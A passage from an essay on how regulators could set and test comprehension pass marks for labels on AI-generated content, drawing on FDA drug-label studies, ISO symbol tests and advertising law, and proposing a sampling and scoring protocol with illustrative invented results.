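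The FDA sets comprehension targets for drug labels according to the medical consequences of a mistake. In the FDA's *Comprehension for OTC Naloxone (CONFER) Pivotal Label Comprehension Study*, interviewers tested a model label for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, on 710 people in 2018. The target was 90% for calling the emergency services immediately, which the FDA considered the most important message. It was 85% for the other steps, such as giving the first dose, and 80% for knowing what the drug was for and recognising an overdose.

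The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set the pass mark for symbols at about two-thirds. Its *Procedures for the development and testing of public information symbols* (1989) called for tests in at least four countries, with at least 100 people in each writing down what they thought a symbol meant. Three judges sorted the answers, and a design could become the standard if more than 66% of people had certainly or probably understood it. ISO wanted testers to apply this rule strictly to safety symbols, but for less important ones they could also count answers that were only marginally right. The pass mark is probably fairly low because a symbol has to work without words in countries with different languages.

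Readers of the next edition, ISO's *Graphical symbols* (2001), had to get the criteria from the committee's secretary, but researchers still commonly use 67%. ISO (2014) suggests adding explanatory text to symbols that people can't understand unaided, and participants in the European Commission's icon test also seemed to want this.

The American pass mark for safety symbols is 85%. Collins, Lerner and Pierman (1982) applied it to workplace symbols in *Symbols for Industrial Safety*, and no design reached it for 10 of their 33 messages, including "exit" and "poison". They thought the most serious problem was a symbol that people took to mean the opposite of what was intended, as had happened with several fire-safety symbols. A draft American standard, quoted in the *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* (1991), combined the 85% mark with a 5% cap on "critical confusions", meaning dangerous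 misreadings. A higher mark and a cap suit signs that protect workers from injury. Even so, the protocol describes symbols for unfamiliar hazards, such as radiation and lasers, as very unlikely to reach 85% among the general public.

The choice of pass mark can decide the result. In *Safety sign comprehension of fiberboard industry employees*, 13 of 22 workplace signs reached 67%, but only five reached 85%. The result can also depend on who is tested. In *Introducing the pictogram-based ocular motor and visual-perceptual symptom scale*, ten drawings of eye symptoms all passed both marks with specialists, but only three did with other people.

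American courts judge misleading advertisements by how many people were misled. When one company sues another over an advertisement that is false only by implication, the plaintiff must show that "a not insubstantial number of consumers" hold the false belief, according to the Advertising Claim Substantiation Handbook's *Implied Claims and Communication Surveys*. This standard sets no percentage, and an advertisement can fail it even if most viewers understood the advertisement correctly. That makes sense if the aim is to stop companies from profiting by deceiving a minority. Surveys can supply the evidence, as in a case on FindLaw in which an appeals court upheld a ruling against a pregnancy test's packaging. *Control Foundations*, a chapter on such surveys, cites evidence that more of them now include a control group.

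| Test | Share who must understand | Allowance for chance | Treatment of misreadings |
|---|---|---|---|
| US naloxone label | 80%, 85% or 90%, depending on the message | Lower end of the range must reach the mark | No separate limit |
| International symbols, 1989 | More than 66% | None | Opposite readings counted separately |
| US safety symbols, draft quoted in 1991 | 85% | None stated | At most 5% dangerous misreadings |
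| US false-advertising suits | No mark | Comparison group | Fails if a "not insubstantial number" are misled |

None of these pass marks suits a label in a feed unchanged. In the FDA's tests, people know that the label matters and can look at it again while they answer. That resembles shopping for medicine, but hardly anyone studies the corner of a video that way. The best label in the video advertising experiment informed about 20% of viewers, so every AI label tested so far would fail an 85% mark in free viewing. A regulator can use the 85% mark to test whether people understand a label in front of them, but it needs a separate mark for what they learn while scrolling.

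### A proposed protocol

The protocol below combines methods from advertising research, medicine labels, symbol tests and the AI-label experiments. No regulator or standards body has adopted it.

Researchers should first decide what the label is for. A label meant only to flag AI content could pass if people learned that AI was involved. A label meant to help people make choices would also have to improve their judgement.

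The researchers should then publish their plan, including the posts, the questions, the marking rules and the pass marks, before they collect any data. The marking rules can decide whether a label passes. In the naloxone study, 96.5% of people gave a correct or acceptable answer about what the drug was for, but only 60.1% gave a strictly correct one. With a target of 80%, a company could have decided whether the label passed by choosing the rule after seeing the answers. Small pilot studies should come first, as the FDA recommends, so researchers can fix obvious faults in the label and the questions cheaply.

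The main test needs two groups, assigned at random, of about 600 people each:

1. **Free viewing.** Everyone scrolls through 24 posts on their own phone and picks one to send to a friend. Twelve posts are human-made and 12 are AI-made. One group sees labels on six of the AI-made posts, and the control group sees the same feed with no labels. Some human-made pictures have false captions and some AI-made ones have true captions, so nobody can judge a claim just by working out how the picture was made. The invitation doesn't mention AI.
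2. **Unaided recall.** People say what they remember about the posts. They then say how they think one particular picture was made, which has a label in the first group's feed.
3. **Recognition.** People pick the labels they saw from a list that includes labels the feed didn't contain.
4. **Comprehension.** Everyone, including the control group, now looks at the label and answers questions about what follows from it, which researchers mark against an answer key.
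5. **New posts.** People judge whether the claims in eight posts they haven't seen are true. A fresh random draw decides who sees these posts with labels.

The comprehension questions should include an "I don't know" option, which the FDA recommends so that people don't feel they have to guess. The FDA also warns against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice option, because people choose it when they are unsure and want to sound responsible. "Check other sources" would have the same effect in a test of AI labels.

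Invented results show what the stages can reveal together.

| Stage (invented results) | Labelled feed | Unlabelled feed |
|---|---|---|
| Mention a label unprompted | 9% | 0% |
| Say that AI made the picture, in their own words | 30% | 5% |
| Pick the right label from the list | 42% | 18% |
| Know, looking at the label, that AI had a part | 90% | 88% |
| Know, looking at the label, that it doesn't settle whether the event happened | 55% | 54% |

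After the usual correction for guessing, the label informed roughly 26% of people while they scrolled (plausible range 22% to 30%). Nearly everyone understood that it meant AI was involved, but almost half also thought it told them whether the event happened. The designer would need to make the label easier to notice and its wording clearer. A single overall score would not have separated these two problems.

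Researchers should keep everyone in the analysis, including people who never noticed the label. If 600 people saw the labelled feed, 180 noticed the label and 171 of those understood it, a company could truthfully report that 95% of the people who noticed the label understood it, although only 28.5% of the whole audience did. Researchers should exclude people only for reasons unrelated to the label, such as a feed that failed to load, and report how many they excluded and why.

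### Older, younger and less literate viewers

An overall pass can hide a failure among the people who most need the label. On calling the emergency services, 94.7% of people with normal literacy gave a correct or acceptable answer, compared with 81.4% of people with low literacy. The overall figure was 90.3%, but the lower end of its range was 87.9%, so the label missed its 90% target. People with low literacy made up a third of the sample because the FDA had deliberately recruited more of them. If they had made up a tenth, with each group's score unchanged, the overall figure would have been about 93% and the label would have passed.

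A test of an AI label should set in advance what share of participants will be older people, younger people and people with low literacy, and publish separate results for each group. The FDA measures literacy with a short reading test because education is an unreliable guide to literacy. In the naloxone study, 42 of the 473 adults and teenagers with normal literacy were adults who hadn't finished high school, while some participants with low literacy had university degrees.

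Teenagers may not do as well as adults with AI labels. They did as well on most of the naloxone messages and better on some, but advertising disclosures barely helped children in the meta-analysis by Eisend and colleagues. The test also needs a large enough separate group of older people, because the *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* cites several studies in which they had more trouble with symbols.

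Requiring every group to pass costs much more than reporting results by group, because each group must include more people. If 88% of 150 older people understand a label, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is 82.8%, which misses an 85% mark even if older people do as well as everyone else. A regulator could require 85% overall and a lower mark, such as 75%, for each group, or pay to test more people in each group.

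### Audio, provenance panels and chat

In an audio test, people should listen while doing something else, such as sorting photographs, because that is how most people listen to podcasts. Some should start partway through, after any opening disclaimer. The recognition test should play short clips of several disclaimers, since people who heard a sentence may not recognise it in writing. China's Morse rhythm for "AI" badly needs this kind of test, because a listener could remember the rhythm without knowing what it means.

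For a provenance panel, such as the one behind a Content Credentials icon, researchers should first count how many people open it unprompted. They should then ask everyone to use it to answer questions, such as who signed the record and what AI changed. Research on medicine leaflets suggests that people will have more trouble finding the answers than understanding them. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of three European leaflets in which people found only 75% of the topics they looked for but understood about 90% of what they found. Overall, they found and understood roughly two-thirds of the topics. Researchers who open the panel at the right page before the test begins would not measure how often people fail to find the information.

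For a chatbot, it makes more sense to limit the share of people who think they are talking to a person, as courts do with the share of people misled by an advertisement. The test should use the service's own customers, or people like them, since survey volunteers may already expect a bot. It should also include conversations with real employees, in case the notice makes customers doubt that those employees are human.

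### How many people a test needs

Suppose 88% of 400 people understand a label and the mark is 85%. The label seems to pass by three points, but another 400 people would have given a slightly different figure. If *p* is the share who answered correctly and *n* is the number of people, the lower end of the 95% range is:

Lower end = p − 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If 88% of 400 people understand the label, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is 0.88 − 1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 400), or about 84.8%, so the label fails. With 600 people it is about 85.4%, and the label passes. The observed rate is the same in both tests, but only the larger one gives enough evidence that the true rate is above 85%.

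| People tested | Lower end if 88% answer correctly | Verdict at an 85% mark | Chance of passing if the true rate is 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 82.8% | Fail | About 25% |
| 400 | 84.8% | Fail | Just under 50% |
| 600 | 85.4% | Pass | About 62% |
| 1,000 | 86.0% | Pass | About 82% |

The last column matters most to whoever is paying for the test. A label that 88% of the public would understand has only slightly better than an even chance of passing with 600 participants, because they may do slightly worse than the public. The FDA accepts a 10% to 20% risk of failing a label that is good enough, and getting the risk below 20% for this label takes about 1,000 participants. A label that 92% of the public would understand would need fewer than 200, so improving a label can be cheaper than enlarging the test.

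For some labels, testing enough people to pass is unrealistic. The naloxone label scored 90.3%, so close to its 90% target that the FDA would have needed roughly 40,000 participants to bring the lower end of the range above the target. The FDA calculated its ranges with an exact method, which gives slightly lower figures than the formula above. By that method, a score of 88% among 600 people has a lower end of about 85.1%, which is still a pass.

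A test is much easier to pass if it ignores the range of uncertainty around the result. *Evaluation of pharmaceutical pictogram comprehension among adults in the Philippines* passed a symbol if at least 45 of 52 people interpreted it correctly. That is 87%, but with so few people the true rate could be as low as about 75%.

For a cap on dangerous misreadings, the upper end of the range must be below the cap. The most dangerous misreading of an AI label would be that software had checked the picture and found it genuine. If 18 of 600 people (3%) made that mistake, the true rate could be as high as 4.7%, and the label would pass a 5% cap. If 24 people (4%) made it, the true rate could be as high as 5.9%, and the label would fail.

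### Who should run the test

Drug companies usually test their own labels, and the FDA reviews the results. Platforms could do the same. Because they hold the live data, they can show two versions of a label to randomly chosen users and compare what happens within days, whereas an outside researcher has to imitate a feed or persuade people to install a browser extension.

A company that wants a pass could choose easy posts and confident readers, or keep testing until it got one. If exactly 85% of people understand a label, it has about a 2.5% chance of passing an 85% mark by luck in one test, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in 20 separate tests. Registering a plan helps only if companies have to register every test, including the ones they abandon.

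Regulators can run a test themselves, as the FDA did for naloxone. Manufacturers had told the FDA that having to study consumers was a barrier to selling the drug without a prescription. The FDA therefore designed a label and hired research firms to test it, so that each manufacturer would have to test only the instructions specific to its own product. FDA reviewers who hadn't helped to run the study checked the results. For three of the questions, they reread the answers of one participant in ten and found no problems with the marking. Elsewhere they found that the contractor had wrongly accepted some answers, but this affected only three people's marks.

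A regulator that tests its own label has a conflict of interest too. The naloxone label fell short of its target on two of eight main messages, but the FDA accepted it. Its reviewers argued that the scoring was very strict, that the result on calling the emergency services was close to the target, and that some people who didn't mention the call at the right moment mentioned it later. They also recommended that manufacturers look for clearer wording. The decision was reasonable with tens of thousands of people dying of overdoses each year, but a company that missed by the same amount could fairly ask for the same leniency.

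Readers can at least criticize the decision, because Cohen, Mahoney and colleagues (2020) published the targets and the results, including both misses, in a medical journal article, *FDA initiative for drug facts label for over-the-counter naloxone*. The European Commission's test of its AI icon is harder to assess without the results. Publishing them is more important because the Commission had a say in both the icon and the verdict.

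Independent researchers have less reason to favour a label, but they lack live data and depend on grants. Miotto and Helberger, two of the AlgoSoc researchers who advised on the EU's Code, recommended testing icons and their messages with users before deployment. They also objected that the first draft left academic institutions off the list of third parties that could report unlabelled content.

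The human rights organisation WITNESS, which works with video, asked in its *Input to the Second Draft of the Code of Practice* that providers that mark AI content publish summaries of their testing and monitoring results. For visible labels, it asked for public access to data so that researchers and civil society could oversee how companies applied the rules. It argued that companies owe the public some openness in return for an easier way to show compliance. But the Code doesn't require deployers to test labels on viewers, so a duty to publish would reveal little about labels unless deployers also had to test them.

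A regulator could write the questions and set the pass marks, a large platform could pay for the test and run it in its own feed, and outside researchers could choose the posts and analyse the answers. The regulator would publish the result whether the label passed or failed. This would give the platform's data to people who have no stake in the outcome, but it would need rules to protect users' privacy and someone other than the platform to pay the researchers.

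### The cost to small publishers

A local newspaper that uses an AI-made illustration once a month can't run a 1,200-person experiment. Even drug companies face this problem. When the FDA was drawing up its guidance, Pink Sheet's *Label Comprehension Guidance May Improve Switch Outlook* reported experts saying that companies might need significantly larger and more expensive studies.

The fairest approach is to test a shared label once and let small publishers use it without further testing, provided they keep the tested size, contrast and position. Large platforms and anyone who designs their own label would have to run a test. An inspector could then check a newspaper's label by measuring it. The drawback is that small publishers would have little reason to invent clearer labels, since the standard one is free.

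A simple test can reduce the number of symbols that need a full comprehension test. In *Exploring the Use of Pictograms in Privacy Agreements*, people saw a symbol with its intended meaning and estimated what percentage of the public would understand it. Symbols with an average estimate under 47% failed, those over 87% passed, and only those in between needed a full comprehension test. But people who already know what a symbol means may overestimate how clear it is, so a low score is more trustworthy than a high one.

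Small interview studies are another option. Yang and colleagues describe a comparison of two leaflet designs in which 16 out of 20 people had to answer correctly on each key point. The European Commission's model design met this standard on three of 15 points, and an alternative met it on eight. Sixteen out of 20 is 80%, but the share of all readers who would answer correctly could be as low as 56%, so a test of this size is better for finding a leaflet's faults than for showing that it has none.

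### Designing to the test

If passing brings legal protection, companies will design labels to pass. That is fine when the test resembles real use, because a label that does well in the test will also do well elsewhere, but it is a problem when a company can learn details of the test that viewers will never encounter. If the mock feed always has a white background, a pale grey label with a dark outline might pass and then disappear against a video of snow. If the main question is "Was AI involved?", companies will prefer labels that repeat those words, even if people misunderstand what they imply about whether a post is true.

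Regulators can make it harder for companies to tailor a label to the test by publishing the method and the pass marks but keeping the posts secret until the test. They can also change the posts, the layout and some of the questions each time. The surest check is to repeat the test in the live service a few months after launch, which would also show whether people had started to ignore the label. If the label did much worse there than in the first test, the company would have to redesign it.

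Yang and colleagues warn that a high overall score can also hide failures on a few critical messages. In a trial of a label for a contraceptive pill sold without a prescription, at least 95% of participants understood each of 10 main messages, but only 89% understood the eleventh, a warning for people who had previously had a blood clot. A company could raise an AI label's average by adding easy questions, so each important message should have its own pass mark.

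### Where the mark belongs

Until there is better evidence, a regulator could use provisional marks that borrow from medicine labels and safety symbols.

| What the test measures | Provisional mark |
|---|---|
| People know, looking at the label, that AI had a part | Lower end of the range above 85% |
| People think the label means that the content is genuine or checked | Upper end of the range below 5% |
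| People learn from the label while scrolling | No fixed mark, but the label must do better than the one it replaces |
| People still believe true posts | Belief falls by no more than five points, allowing for chance |

The third mark is relative because nobody knows how high a good label can score in free viewing. The fourth would need a large test. With 600 people in each group and one true post per person, chance alone could shift measured belief by about five points in either direction, so even a harmless label would often fail. Asking each person about several true posts would help. A regulator that wanted people to learn from labels how much AI had done, or to understand that a label doesn't settle whether a post is true, would add a mark for each.

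An 85% pass mark is familiar, but that is a weak reason to use it. Even in medicine, nobody has shown that reaching a pass mark makes people safer. Yang and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of regulated medicine information, and none directly showed a reduction in medication errors, side effects or deaths. According to *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States*, people often score about 90% on individual statements but may do worse when they must combine several to decide whether a drug is right for them. The pass marks are based on experts' judgement of how serious a mistake would be.

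Platforms could measure this directly for AI labels by showing several labels at random in live feeds for a few months. The labels would have the same size and position, but the share of people who understand the wording would range from 50% to 95%. Researchers would then ask people about posts they had seen, including the fake doctor's advertisement for joint supplements.

| Share who understand the wording | Believe the fake doctor (invented result A) | Believe the fake doctor (invented result B) |
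|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 67% | 30% | 36% |
| 85% | 29% | 28% |
| 95% | 28% | 20% |

In result A, labels achieve nearly all of their benefit by 67%, so requiring 85% would reject useful labels for little gain. In result B, the benefit keeps growing, and even 85% might be too low. Belief in genuine videos would need the same check.

Neither result would set the pass mark by itself, since a regulator would still have to decide how many people can acceptably be deceived by a fake doctor. The naloxone targets are a sensible precedent because they set the highest mark for avoiding the mistake most likely to kill someone. By the same principle, a label on an AI-generated doctor selling medicine should face a stricter test than one on an AI-generated holiday beach.
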